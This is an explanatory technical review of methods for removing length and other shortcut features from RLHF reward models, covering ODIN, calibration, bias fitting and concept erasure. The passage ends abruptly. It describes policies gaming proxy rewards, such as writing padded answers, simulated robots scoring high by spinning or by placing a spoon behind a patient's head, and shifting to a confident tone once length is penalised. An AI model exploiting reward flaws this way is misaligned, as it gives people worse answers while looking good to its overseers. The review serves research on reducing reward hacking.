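# Removing known shortcut features from reward models: does it improve generalization?

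## What is a shortcut in a reward model, and what would removing it achieve?

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number that estimates how good the answer is. Chatbot developers need one because nobody has a formula for helpfulness or tact. But people can choose the better of two answers, and a model trained to predict many such choices can score answers that no person has seen. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the full procedure, known as RLHF, in three steps: train a language model that can follow users' questions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimize the language model against the reward model's scores. Lambert calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective".

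A reward model often learns to rely on features that accompany preferred answers without making them better. Length is the best-known example. Once such a feature has been identified, researchers have three main ways to try to remove it: they separate its contribution from the rest of the score, erase the direction that represents it inside the model, or train on pairs of answers that differ only in that feature. Whether the corrected model judges unfamiliar answers better is a separate and harder question.

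### From comparisons to a score

A reward model is usually a language model with a different final layer. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) describes replacing the final layer, which predicts words, with a linear layer that outputs one number at the last token of the text.

The training data consist of prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. A formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 links the scores r(A) and r(B) of two answers to the probability that a person prefers A:

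P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

The difference between the two scores is therefore the log odds of the choice, as *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) puts it. Training minimizes the average of

loss = −log P(preferred answer beats rejected answer)

Suppose the model scores answer A at 1.5 and answer B at 0.5. The gap is 1, so the predicted chance that a person prefers A is about 73%. The loss is 0.31 if the annotator picked A and 1.31 if the annotator picked B. In the second case, the next training step pushes the two scores towards each other. Widening the gap to 3 raises the predicted chance to 95% and cuts the loss to 0.05 when the annotator picks A.

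This formula uses only the difference between the two answers' scores, so adding ten points to both changes nothing. It also doesn't include the reason for the choice, so a 3-point gap lowers the loss by the same amount whether it comes from A's accuracy or A's word count.

### How developers use the score

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N, in which a policy (the language model that writes the answers) produces N answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) reports a typical result for mathematics, in which a small reward model with N = 16 raised a larger model's average accuracy on four benchmarks from 64.4% to 66.5%.

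Reinforcement learning goes further and changes the policy itself, so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Developers rarely let it run free. They subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting policy, measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

objective = average score − β × KL(new policy, starting policy)

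The optimal policy gives each answer a probability proportional to its old probability times exp(r/β), where r is the answer's score and β is the weight of the penalty. Suppose the starting policy wrote two answers equally often and their scores differ by one point. The optimal policy writes the higher-scoring answer 2.7 times as often with β = 1, and about 22,000 times as often with β = 0.1. A small, systematic error in the score can therefore cause a large change in behaviour. According to *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, one purpose of the penalty is to keep the policy's answers similar to the text the reward model was trained on, where its scores are more likely to be accurate.

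### Length as a shortcut

A shortcut is a feature that predicts preference in the training data but does not itself make an answer better, so a model that relies on it fails on other data. The term comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020), which illustrates it with a network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always in the top right or bottom left corner and the moons in the other two. The network did very well on new pictures of the same kind but did no better than guessing once the shapes moved, because it had learned their positions. Ordinary test data could not have revealed this because they had the same arrangement.

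Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) made the classic measurement for reward models in *A Long Way to Go*. They trained reward models on three collections of comparisons: WebGPT (long answers to general questions, judged by people), Stack (technical questions, judged by upvotes) and RLCD (dialogues with machine-generated preferences). They optimized a 7-billion-parameter Llama model against each. The average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT. To see how much of the gain in reward was due to length, they sorted answers into bins 20 tokens wide and measured the gain within each bin. The gain within bins was only 2% of the total on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack.

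Singhal and colleagues next replaced the learned reward with one based only on how close an answer came to a target length. Simulated annotators preferred the resulting answers to the starting model's 56% of the time on WebGPT, compared with 58% for the learned reward. On RLCD, the figures were 64% for the length-only reward and 63% for the learned reward. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that the simulated annotators, which were themselves language models, may have favoured long answers. That bias cannot fully explain the results, because picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave even longer text on both datasets, yet those answers were preferred only 48% of the time on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD. The models were small by today's standards, so the figures are better read as history of the problem than as estimates for current systems.

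Singhal and colleagues found that the rule "always prefer the longer answer" agrees with the WebGPT labels 55.7% of the time, barely better than chance. Yet the trained model's scores correlated with length at 0.72 among answers to the same prompt, so a weak tendency in the labels had become a dominant one in the scores. They traced this to the training examples on which the model was confident. Most of those examples followed the length rule, as did most of the model's confident mistakes.

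Length is only one possible shortcut. When Xu and colleagues removed the mathematics question and gave the reward model only the solution, best-of-16 selection still reached 66.1%, compared with 66.5% with the question present. They trained their reward models on correct/incorrect labels rather than comparisons. Changing the numbers in the question did affect the scores, so the models did not ignore it entirely. But if removing the question hardly changes the ranking, the ranking depends little on whether the solution answers that question.

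### Why comparisons cannot identify the cause

Collecting more comparisons may not fix this. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) imagine a robot arm that should pick up a box big enough for toys. Every comparison shows a large red box and a small blue one, and the annotator always favours the large red one. Each choice carries at most one bit of information, which cannot show whether the annotator chose the box for its size or its colour.

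Suppose the score is a × size + b × redness, and the winner of every training pair leads by one unit on both. The gap in score is then a + b in every pair. A model that uses only size (a = 2, b = 0) and a model that uses only colour (a = 0, b = 2) therefore have identical losses, and more pairs of the same kind would not separate them. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) makes the same observation about language models, where preference data leave the reward underdetermined whatever the sample size. Real data are more informative than this example because short answers sometimes win. But where such pairs are few and annotators are noisy, a model can easily fit them as labelling mistakes.

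So something other than the labels has to determine which feature the reward model relies on, and it doesn't always favour the shortcut. In one of Hwang and colleagues' simulated tasks, the goal was to push the larger of two cubes, and the larger cube was the same colour throughout training. After they swapped the colours, a reward model that used a numerical description of the scene still ranked 98.7% of pairs correctly, while one that used images ranked only 61% correctly. Because the confound was the same for both models, the difference in accuracy came from the form of the input and the network that processed it.

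Tien, He and colleagues (2022) give the fullest demonstration of what happens when a reward model learns a shortcut, in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They worked with simulated robots, where the true reward is known. For each task, they used the true reward to generate 52,326 comparisons, trained a reward model on them, and then optimized a policy against that model.

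| Task | Reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons | Success rate, policy trained on learned reward | Success rate, policy trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks the learned reward gave the failing policy a higher score than the good one, so the optimizer was not at fault. In the feeding task, nearly all the training examples approached the mouth from the front, so the signed distance between spoon and mouth predicted preference about as well as the absolute distance. The reward model learned the signed distance, which scores a spoon behind the patient's head higher than a spoon in the mouth. In the reaching task, high arm speed was slightly correlated with reward, and the optimized robot folded its arm and spun.

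Tien and colleagues also tried deleting input features that had no bearing on the true reward. In the reaching task, performance improved almost in step with the number deleted. In the feeding task, deletion did not help, because the misleading feature was the distance to the mouth, which is relevant to the true reward but which the model had learned in the wrong form. The itch-scratching policy still failed after deletion, more data and a larger network, and improved sharply only when they added a ready-made signal for "scratched". These were small networks with synthetic preferences, and the deletion was cleaner than anything available for text, since nobody can remove the length from an answer before giving it to a language model. Still, the results suggest that deleting irrelevant features may not help when the model has learned a relevant feature in the wrong form.

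### Three meanings of better generalization

Claims that a correction "improves generalization" can refer to three different results.

The narrowest kind of generalization is ranking pairs correctly when the target feature, the shortcut that the correction is meant to remove, is reversed. For length, this means pairs in which the better answer is shorter. Hwang and colleagues ran the robot version of this test with image inputs. On a picking task, the ordinary reward model ranked 83.3% of pairs correctly with the training colours and 16.7% with the colours swapped. The two figures add up to 100%, as one would expect if the model tracked only colour. Passing such a test shows that the model no longer follows the target feature, but doesn't show what it follows instead.

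A broader claim is that removing a shortcut helps on new prompts and domains, where nobody has deliberately reversed a particular cue. Hwang and colleagues also tested this, using a manipulation task absent from training. The ordinary model's accuracy was 54.7%, compared with 66.3% for the better of their two methods. Both methods use annotators' stated reasons to show which feature mattered.

The third meaning, and the one that matters to users, is that a policy optimized against the corrected score writes better answers. A reward model's accuracy is normally measured on audit data, a fixed set of prompts and answers. But an optimized policy produces its own answers, the policy-induced data, and most of these are answers that the reward model scores highly, including some it scores highly by mistake. Tien and colleagues' robots are an example of how much the two kinds of data can differ.

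Removing a shortcut can also lower a reward model's accuracy while improving the policy trained on it. Singhal and colleagues rebalanced the Stack comparisons so that longer answers did not win more often than shorter ones. The reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs fell from 70% to 61.9%, but the policy trained on it wrote answers averaging 148 tokens instead of 257, and simulated annotators preferred them to the standard policy's answers 57% of the time. On RLCD, the same rebalancing left most of the correlation with length in place and made the policy worse.

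### Two expectations

The hope is that a reward model without its shortcut has to rely on quality. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) builds on this idea, arguing that a robust reward should not change with attributes, such as length or style, that have no causal effect on true quality. According to *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025), a reward computed only from the non-spurious part of an answer depends on stable causal factors, so it generalizes better and is harder to exploit. The paper acknowledges that recovering those factors uniquely from data requires further assumptions. There is some precedent in image recognition. Geirhos and colleagues report that altering training images to block reliance on surface texture worked.

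A pessimist would expect the model, or the policy trained on it, to move to the next easiest cue once a shortcut is removed. Lamparth and colleagues write that "removing a feature from the reward does not remove the pressure to exploit it". They use the term bias substitution for cases where reducing reliance on one shortcut shifts optimization onto another, such as a confident tone, and they argue that audit data alone cannot rule this out. Geirhos and colleagues describe a hiring tool at Amazon that favoured men. Removing applicants' names did not help, because the model could infer gender from the names of women's colleges. The tool recovered the same feature by another route, whereas bias substitution involves a feature the correction did not target, and a correction can suffer from either problem.

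A hypothetical example shows why both camps are partly right: removing a shortcut can improve a reward model but still leave it exploitable. Suppose a score is 0.2 × quality + 0.5 × length + 0.3 × confidence, with all three on the same scale. Deleting the length term raises quality's share of the weights from a fifth to two fifths, which is an improvement and may well produce better rankings. But confidence now has the largest weight, and a policy can probably learn to sound more confident more easily than it can become more accurate. If length also carried some information about quality, deleting it removes some of that information.

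The effect of removing a shortcut depends largely on whether the model is retrained. A post-hoc correction, which adjusts a finished model or its scores, can at best expose what the model has already learned about quality. Retraining on data in which length no longer predicts the label makes the model rely on other features, and it will use whichever ones most easily separate the preferred responses from the rejected ones in that data.

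## Can the part of a score that comes from length be separated from the part that comes from quality?

The obvious way to stop a reward model from favouring long answers is to subtract a fixed amount from the score for every token or character. The right amount is hard to choose because reward models score on different scales, so a penalty that cancels one model's bias toward length may be far too small for another. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) tested a common setting, 0.001 points per character, on 33 public reward models. The penalty raised accuracy on average, but it changed no rankings for some models with a strong bias toward long answers, and it made other models favour short ones.

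A better correction would estimate how much of each score comes from length and remove that much. Methods that attempt this treat the score as a sum:

score = quality part + length part

Human comparisons show only which answer people prefer, so they cannot by themselves separate the effect of length on a score from the effect of quality. Every method has to add an assumption about how length contributes to the score, and the result depends a good deal on whether that assumption holds.

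### ODIN: a second output for length

The two-output approach goes back to *ODIN* (2024), in which Chen, Zhu and colleagues replaced the single set of weights in the reward model's last layer with two, called heads. Both heads take as input the answer's features, the list of numbers that the rest of the network computes from the answer. One head outputs a quality score r_Q and the other a length score r_L. Training minimizes the sum of three losses.

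The ranking loss is the usual Bradley-Terry loss, applied to the sum of the two heads, r_Q + r_L.

This loss separates nothing by itself. If two points of an answer's score move from one head to the other, the sum stays the same and so does the loss. The length loss does the separating:

length loss = |corr(r_Q, length)| − corr(r_L, length)

Here corr is the Pearson correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line. The loss reaches its minimum of −1 when the quality head's score has no correlation with the token count and the length head's score has a correlation of 1 with it. Chen and colleagues compute the loss over each training batch, once for the preferred answers and once for the rejected ones.

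The orthogonality loss is the absolute value of the dot product of the two heads' weights:

orthogonality loss = |W_Q · W_L|

The loss is zero when the two heads' weights are at right angles, which means that the heads use different directions in the features. It would also be zero if all the quality head's weights were zero, so Chen and colleagues normalize both sets of weights.

The length head is discarded after training, and reinforcement learning uses only the quality head's score, r_Q. The length head is meant to capture whatever length can explain about the annotators' choices, leaving the quality head to explain the rest. If annotators sometimes preferred long answers because those answers were more complete, the length head can capture that preference for completeness too, and it is then lost when the head is discarded.

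Chen and colleagues trained ODIN and an ordinary reward model on 22,065 examples from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations that volunteers wrote and ranked. Both models started from Vicuna-7B, a small chat model from 2023. On the test pairs, the correlation between score and length was 0.45 for the ordinary model and −0.03 for ODIN. ODIN's overall accuracy was only slightly lower, at 69.2% compared with 70.1%. The correlation between the rankings by score and by length also disappeared, although the training had targeted only linear correlation.

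The picture is less flattering when the test pairs are split by which answer was longer:

| Reward model | Accuracy when the preferred answer is longer | Accuracy when the preferred answer is shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.8% | 39.3% |
| ODIN without the orthogonality loss | 83.3% | 44.8% |
| ODIN | 82.4% | 45.4% |

The right-hand column shows results on the narrow test of generalization, where the shortcut favors the wrong answer. ODIN improved by six points on this test but still scored below chance.

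The policy results are better. Chen and colleagues optimized Vicuna-7B against each reward model with two reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and ReMax, and had GPT-4 compare the resulting policies' answers with the original Vicuna's on 300 prompts. Because GPT-4 favours long answers, they trained policies under many settings and compared the best ones at each average length. At 210 tokens and above, ODIN's best policies beat those trained on the ordinary reward model, even though the ordinary model had the benefit of more tuning, a cap on extreme rewards and a length penalty. Eight college students also preferred ODIN's policies at each of the three lengths tested, on 60 prompts per comparison. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, ODIN's policy scored 34.6% at an average of 230 tokens, compared with 33.9% for the ordinary one. Scores on three other benchmarks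 barely changed.

Matching the average lengths was a good design because it makes the advantage hard to attribute to verbosity. The advantage could still come from some other feature that GPT-4 and the quality head both happen to reward. The reward model's test pairs came from the same collection as its training pairs, so Chen and colleagues did not test its accuracy in an unfamiliar domain.

### Calibration: subtracting the average score at each length

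ODIN requires training a new reward model. Huang and colleagues wanted a correction that works on existing models and needs only a batch of scored answers. They assume that the part of the score that comes from length depends only on length and changes gradually with it, and that true quality is, on average, the same at every length. If both assumptions hold, any trend in the average score with length must be bias, and subtracting the trend leaves quality.

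The simplest version averages the scores of all answers of similar length. The version they prefer uses LOWESS, a standard way of drawing a smooth curve through scattered points:

1. For each answer, take the fraction of the data closest to it in length.
2. Fit a straight line to those points, giving more weight to the closest ones, and read off the line's value at the answer's own length.
3. Reduce the weight of points far from the fitted curve, so that a few odd scores cannot bend it, and refit. Repeat this a few times.
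4. Subtract the curve's value from the answer's score.

Suppose a reward model gives 2.0 to a 300-token answer and 1.6 to a 150-token answer to the same prompt, and the fitted curve rises by 0.4 for every 100 tokens. If the curve is zero at zero tokens, the length part is 1.2 for the long answer and 0.6 for the short one. Subtracting these leaves 0.8 and 1.0, so the short answer now scores higher. Only the curve's 0.6 rise between the two lengths affects the comparison, because adding a constant to the curve would change both corrected scores equally.

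The flip assumes that the whole slope is bias. But the curve estimates the average score at each length, which includes any real tendency of longer answers to be better. If half the slope reflected real quality, the proper deduction would be 0.6 for the long answer and 0.3 for the short one. The corrected scores would then be 1.4 and 1.3, and the long answer would rightly win. The scores alone don't show which case applies. Huang and colleagues accept that the assumption can fail for some kinds of prompt, such as those that ask for brevity, and include an adjustable coefficient, γ, that multiplies the curve before it is subtracted. Later methods vary the correction with the prompt.

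They tested calibration on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, covering chat, safety and reasoning. Across the 33 models, the average size of the rank correlation between score and length fell from 0.29 to 0.02. A correlation near zero was almost guaranteed, because they fitted the curve to the same answers they used to measure it. The benchmark score, which is more informative, rose by 2.9 points on average, or by 3.1 when they applied a length penalty first, and no model lost more than about a point. The simpler averaging method was riskier. On a different class of reward model, derived from chat models, it cut one model's score from 71.5 to 49.9.

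Some of this gain probably comes from the benchmark. Always picking the shorter answer is right 60% of the time on RewardBench, and 90% of the time on its hardest chat questions, so any correction that moves a model towards short answers will tend to score well there. Huang and colleagues found the best average result at γ = 1.4, which subtracts more than the estimated bias. There would be less reason to expect subtracting too much to help on a benchmark that favors neither short nor long answers.

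In RewardBench's hard chat questions, the longer answer tends to be the wrong one, and the correction helped most on these questions for the reward models with the strongest preference for length. RewardBench also covers several domains, but the correction used the lengths and scores of the test answers. In a second experiment, eight reward models judged the responses of 184 language models to the 805 instructions in AlpacaEval, a benchmark of open-ended requests. The correction generally brought the reward models' rankings closer to those of Chatbot Arena, where people vote between anonymous models.

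To test the effect on policies, Huang and colleagues used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs of answers without a reinforcement learning loop. For each of about 60,000 instructions, a reward model picked the best and worst of five sampled answers, and the policy trained on those pairs. The outcome measure was length-controlled win rate, in which GPT-4 compares answers and a statistical adjustment removes GPT-4's preference for length. In four combinations of policy and reward model, calibration raised this rate by about 7 to 10 points, for example from 41.0% to 50.5%, and shortened the answers by 15% to 24%.

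In that example, the plain length penalty had already reached 48.4%, so most of the improvement did not require a fitted curve. The metric also relies on much the same assumption as the correction, that a judge's preference for length should be subtracted. Huang and colleagues did not test best-of-N selection.

### Bias fitting: putting the curve into training

ODIN's length loss can miss a dependence on length because it uses Pearson correlation, which measures only linear trends. Suppose answers of 50, 100 and 150 tokens score 0, 1 and 0 on average. The correlation with length is zero, yet the score depends entirely on length, and a policy would soon learn to write 100-token answers. ODIN's rank correlations suggest that nothing this extreme happened there, but the loss would not have prevented it.

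Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, close this gap with a method called FiMi-RM. They begin by training an ordinary reward model and leaving its bias in place. Next they train a tiny network of about 6,400 parameters, which receives only an answer's token count and learns to predict the reward model's score. Whatever it predicts successfully must be related to length, whether the relation is a line, a plateau or a hump. Finally they resume training the reward model with an added penalty:

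loss = ranking loss + |corr(score, score predicted from length)|

Training alternates between the reward model and the small network, with eight steps for each. As the reward model loses one pattern of dependence on length, the small network is trained to detect any that remains.

In the reward models that Zhao and colleagues examined, the fitted curve rose steeply up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and in some cases fell slightly. A fixed penalty per token would therefore be too small for short answers and too large for long ones. Zhao and colleagues also class Huang and colleagues' calibration as a linear method, which is only partly right because calibration fits straight lines within small neighbourhoods, and together those lines trace a curve. Unlike calibration, bias fitting uses the curve during training, so the reward model can adjust its features to rank pairs without relying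 on length.

They used dialogues from Anthropic's collection of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, with 30,000 pairs for training the reward models and about 5,000 for testing. These are the results for reward models and policies based on Qwen2.5-7B, where the win rates are length-controlled and measured against the policy before optimization:

| Reward model | Accuracy, all pairs | Preferred answer longer | Preferred answer shorter | Win rate, best of 8 | Win rate, DPO |
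|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70.1% | 80.7% | 56.9% | 68.3% | 58.6% |
| Length penalty | 70.5% | 79.8% | 59.0% | 69.2% | 57.7% |
| ODIN | 70.1% | 78.6% | 59.5% | 71.4% | 58.9% |
| FiMi-RM | 69.8% | 73.6% | 65.7% | 72.6% | 62.2% |

Bias fitting was the most accurate method on pairs in which the shorter answer was preferred. With Gemma2-9B as the base, its accuracy on those pairs was 66.4%, compared with 56.7% for ODIN and 47.6% for the ordinary reward model. Its policies also beat ODIN's on Gemma, by 3.2 points under best-of-8 and 1.5 under DPO. A separate run with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, did not include ODIN. In that run, the bias-fitting policy had a length-controlled win rate of 67.4%, compared with 58.8% for the ordinary reward model, and its answers were 22% shorter.

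We don't know how bias fitting compares with calibration. Zhao and colleagues discuss Huang and colleagues' calibration method but did not run it, and the two papers' win rates can't be compared directly because they come from different policies, data and opponents. This omission is unfortunate because calibration takes less compute and is the closest alternative.

The evidence that the curve has to be non-linear is also weak. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the small network with a straight line, the best-of-8 win rate was 71.7%, less than a percentage point below the full method. Two other non-linear networks did slightly worse than the line, and a polynomial did worse than no correction at all. With 805 prompts, the standard error of a win rate near 72% is about 1.6 points, so these differences could easily be noise. Bias fitting's advantage over ODIN also varies with the model. In an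 earlier version of the paper, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) ran DPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter model and got 73.8% with bias fitting, 73.2% with ODIN and 73.7% with the ordinary reward model.

Like ODIN, bias fitting has been put through the reversed-shortcut test and the policy test, but its reward model has not been tested on ranking pairs from a domain absent from training. The closest experiment is a run in which Zhao and colleagues trained on a mixture of eight preference datasets. The best-of-8 win rate rose from 62.0% to 66.6% while the average length hardly changed, which suggests that the correction does more than select shorter answers.

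### Why zero correlation can hide a preference for length

A reward model is meant to rank answers to the same prompt. ODIN and calibration bring the correlations between score and length close to zero, but these correlations pool answers to many prompts. A model with a pooled correlation of zero could still strongly prefer longer answers to every prompt.

Take two prompts, one that invites short answers and one that invites long ones:

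| Prompt | Length | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 tokens | 1.0 |
| A | 200 tokens | 2.0 |
| B | 300 tokens | 0.5 |
| B | 400 tokens | 1.5 |

The correlation between length and score over the four answers is exactly zero. Yet for each prompt the longer answer scores a full point more, and best-of-N selection would pick it every time. The pooled figure adds up two different things:

pooled covariance = average covariance within prompts + covariance between the prompts' averages

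In the example, the first term is 25 and the second is −25, so a straight line fitted to all four answers would be flat, and subtracting it would correct nothing. Prompt B has longer answers but lower scores overall, which hides the preference for length within each prompt. If the prompts with longer answers had higher scores overall, the line would be too steep, and subtracting it could make the model favour short answers.

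Because the Bradley-Terry loss depends only on score differences between answers to the same prompt, the training data don't determine whether prompt B's scores should be higher or lower than prompt A's. A reward model can therefore reduce a penalty on the pooled correlation between score and length by lowering its scores for all answers to prompts that attract long ones, without changing how it ranks the answers to any prompt. ODIN looks particularly exposed to this problem because it computes one correlation over the preferred answers in a batch and another over the rejected ones, so each mostly compares answers to different prompts.

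ODIN's own results suggest that something like this happened. Annotators preferred the longer answer in 66% of the test pairs. Combining that share with the accuracies on the two kinds of pair shows that the ordinary reward model scored the longer answer higher in about 78% of pairs, and ODIN in about 73%. Although the pooled correlation fell from 0.45 to roughly zero, ODIN favored the longer answer only slightly less often than the ordinary model did, and still more often than the annotators did.

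Bias fitting does better by the same calculation, even though its penalty is also pooled. On Zhao and colleagues' Qwen test pairs, the ordinary model chose the longer answer about 65% of the time, ODIN 63% and FiMi-RM, the bias-fitting model, 58%, compared with 59% for the annotators. FiMi-RM therefore no longer amplifies the preference for longer answers in the labels. This doesn't prove that the method succeeded, since the annotators' choices may also contain a length bias.

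Huang and colleagues also pool their rank correlations for calibration over the whole benchmark, so the fall in these correlations to almost zero does not show that the corrected models stopped favouring the longer of two answers to the same prompt.

The relation between length and score among answers to the same prompt is easy to measure. Singhal and colleagues sampled eight answers to each prompt, computed the correlation between length and score within each set, and averaged the results. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) describes sampling 50 answers per prompt, ranking them by score, and plotting the average length at each rank, which also reveals nonlinear relations. Every prompt contributes one answer to every rank, so differences between prompts cancel out.

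Even a modest remaining slope between length and score can matter once a policy is optimized against the score. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) tested this on competition mathematics with a critic, a model that estimates how good an answer is during reinforcement learning. Training on the critic's score with no length correction made the policy's answers 35% shorter. Subtracting the full length curve from the reward made them 34% longer, and they ran into the cap on answer length. According to the paper, the policy follows whatever dependence on length remains in the reward. Long answers were less often correct in the data used to fit the critic, so it was presumably right to score them somewhat lower, and subtracting the whole curve removed this justified difference along with the bias.

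## What happens when a shortcut's direction is erased from the model's internal representation?

The corrections described so far all start from a token count, but hedging and agreement with the user have no comparable count. Concept erasure needs only two sets of example answers, one with the feature and one without. It uses them to find how the reward model represents the feature internally, then edits that representation so that a linear classifier can no longer detect the feature.

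### Projecting a direction out

As a reward model processes an answer, each layer produces a list of numbers called a hidden state. The last layer, the reward head, computes the score by multiplying each number in the final hidden state by a weight and adding up the results. If h is the final hidden state and w is the list of weights, the score is the dot product w · h.

Researchers often treat a feature such as hedging as a direction in the space of hidden states, so that hedged answers lie further along it than direct ones. The simplest way to find the direction is a difference-of-means probe:

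p = (average h with the feature − average h without it), rescaled to length 1

Null-space projection then subtracts the part of each hidden state that lies along p:

h_null = h − (p · h) p

Suppose a hidden state is h = (3, 1), the reward weights are w = (1, 2), and the probe is p = (0.6, 0.8). The original score is 3 + 2 = 5. The amount of h along p is 1.8 + 0.8 = 2.6, so the projection subtracts 2.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.56, 2.08) and leaves (1.44, −1.08). The new score is 1.44 − 2.16 = −0.72.

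The fall from 5 to −0.72 means little by itself, because only differences between answers' scores matter. Suppose a second answer has the hidden state (2, 1). Its score falls from 4 to −0.40, so it goes from 1 point below the first answer to 0.32 above it.

Editing the weights instead of the hidden state gives the same result. The component of the weights w along the shortcut direction p is 0.6 + 1.6 = 2.2, and removing it leaves (−0.32, 0.24). Applied to the original hidden state h, these weights give −0.96 + 0.24 = −0.72. Erasing a direction just before a linear reward head is therefore equivalent to changing the head's weights. The rest of the network still represents length or hedging exactly as before, and only the final weighted sum changes.

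Erasing the direction p can also change how the model ranks two answers, because the gap between their scores changes by (p · w) times the difference in their positions along p. If the reward head gave p no weight (p · w = 0), the scores stay the same. Because p points from one group's average to the other's, the two groups of examples used to build the probe have exactly the same average score after the edit. Whether the averages also match for other answers has to be tested.

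### What linear erasure guarantees

An older method finds the direction by training a linear classifier to detect the feature. Projecting out the classifier's direction usually leaves some of the feature behind, because several directions can each carry part of it. *Null It Out* (2020) therefore introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which trains a classifier, projects out its direction, and repeats both steps on what remains. Each round removes one dimension when the feature has two values.

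Many of those rounds may be unnecessary. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) removed gender from word representations with either 35 rounds of INLP or a single projection along the difference of means. The single projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well and changed the similarities between other words less.

*LEACE* (2023) explains why one projection can be enough. The paper proves that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess at a feature if and only if the average hidden state is the same for every value of that feature. Projecting out the difference of means makes the averages equal, so it comes with this guarantee on the data used to compute them. Many other edits do too, and LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the one that changes the hidden states least on average:

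x_new = x − W⁺PW(x − average x)

Here W rescales the hidden states so that they vary equally in all directions, P picks out the part that varies with the feature, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. For a feature with two values, LEACE moves each hidden state in the direction of the line between the average hidden states for those values, as the simpler projection does. The distance depends on the best linear prediction of the feature, which accounts for correlations within the hidden state.

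The guarantee covers only linear classifiers. Suppose half the long answers sit at −1 on some axis and half at +1, while all the short ones sit at 0. The averages are equal, so a linear classifier learns nothing, but squaring the values separates the groups perfectly. A linear reward head cannot compute a square, so this matters little when the edit is to the last hidden state. When the edit is to an early layer, the non-linear layers after it might recover the feature. *Shielded Representations* (2023) tries to remove such non-linear information by using the gradients of a small neural network, instead of a linear classifier, to decide what to remove.

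Even at the last layer, erasure can leave a shortcut usable, for a less obvious reason. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a reward model ranks pairs of answers, and a linear score can still favor one group in those comparisons when both groups have the same average. Suppose three long answers score 0, 0 and 3, and every short answer scores 1. Both groups average 1, but a short answer beats a randomly chosen long one two times out of three.

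The guarantee also does not prevent the projection from removing other information from the representation. If the long answers in the example set are also more accurate, the difference of means points partly towards accuracy, so the projection removes some information about accuracy too.

### How a probe can remove the wrong thing

A trained probe can detect a concept perfectly and still point in the wrong direction. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove that this can happen even when some numbers in the hidden state represent only the unwanted concept, others represent only the main task, and the concept's own numbers are enough to classify every example. Their probe is a maximum-margin classifier, which leaves the widest possible gap between examples with the concept and examples without it. If the main-task numbers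 also happen to separate these two groups among the examples nearest the boundary, giving them a little weight widens the gap, so the trained probe uses them even though they add nothing to its accuracy.

Their example is a classifier that predicts someone's profession without using gender. Suppose the first number in the hidden state represents profession, the second represents gender, and the classifier looks only at the sign of the first. The correct gender probe would be (0, 1), but training produces a slanted one, say (0.6, 0.8). Consider two people with the same profession and different genders, at (1, 3) and (1, −3). Projecting out the slanted probe moves them to (−0.8, 0.6) and (2.08, −1.56). The classifier now assigns them different professions solely because of their gender, which it ignored before the projection.

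Kumar and colleagues then ran INLP on classifiers trained not to use the concept, so a good method should have left them unchanged. One task was to detect number words in sentences, with sentence length as the unwanted concept. Accuracy eventually fell to 50%, no better than guessing, and it fell faster when the concept was more strongly correlated with the task. On a contradiction-detection task with the presence of negation words as the concept, INLP also reduced the classifier to guessing unless the concept and the task were uncorrelated.

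Stopping early, as users of INLP often do, did not solve the problem. In the number-word task, when the concept and label agreed 80% of the time, accuracy first dropped after about seven rounds. By then, changing a sentence's length shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before the erasure started.

Kumar and colleagues expect other methods based on trained probes to fail in similar ways. A difference-of-means probe uses no classifier, but it has a related weakness. If hedged answers in the examples are wrong more often than unhedged ones, the probe will point partly towards wrongness. The remedy is to build the probe from matched pairs, in which the same answer to the same question is written once with the feature and once without, so little else differs between the averages.

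### Erasing length, hedging and position from five reward models

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) applied difference-of-means probes to five reward models. Three are recent models from Skywork, built on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-0.6B. One is from AllenAI and also built on Llama-3.1-8B. The last is a much older model built on DeBERTa, a small language model. As a post-hoc correction, the paper projected the probe directions out of the last hidden state before the reward head.

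For the length probe, a language model solved grade-school mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark many times, and one correct and one incorrect solution to each problem were selected. The model then rewrote the correct solution to be much wordier, which raised the average length from 171 to 477 words. The probe is the difference between the wordy and concise correct solutions. An unbiased reward model should prefer the correct solution to the incorrect one equally often whether the correct one is wordy or concise.

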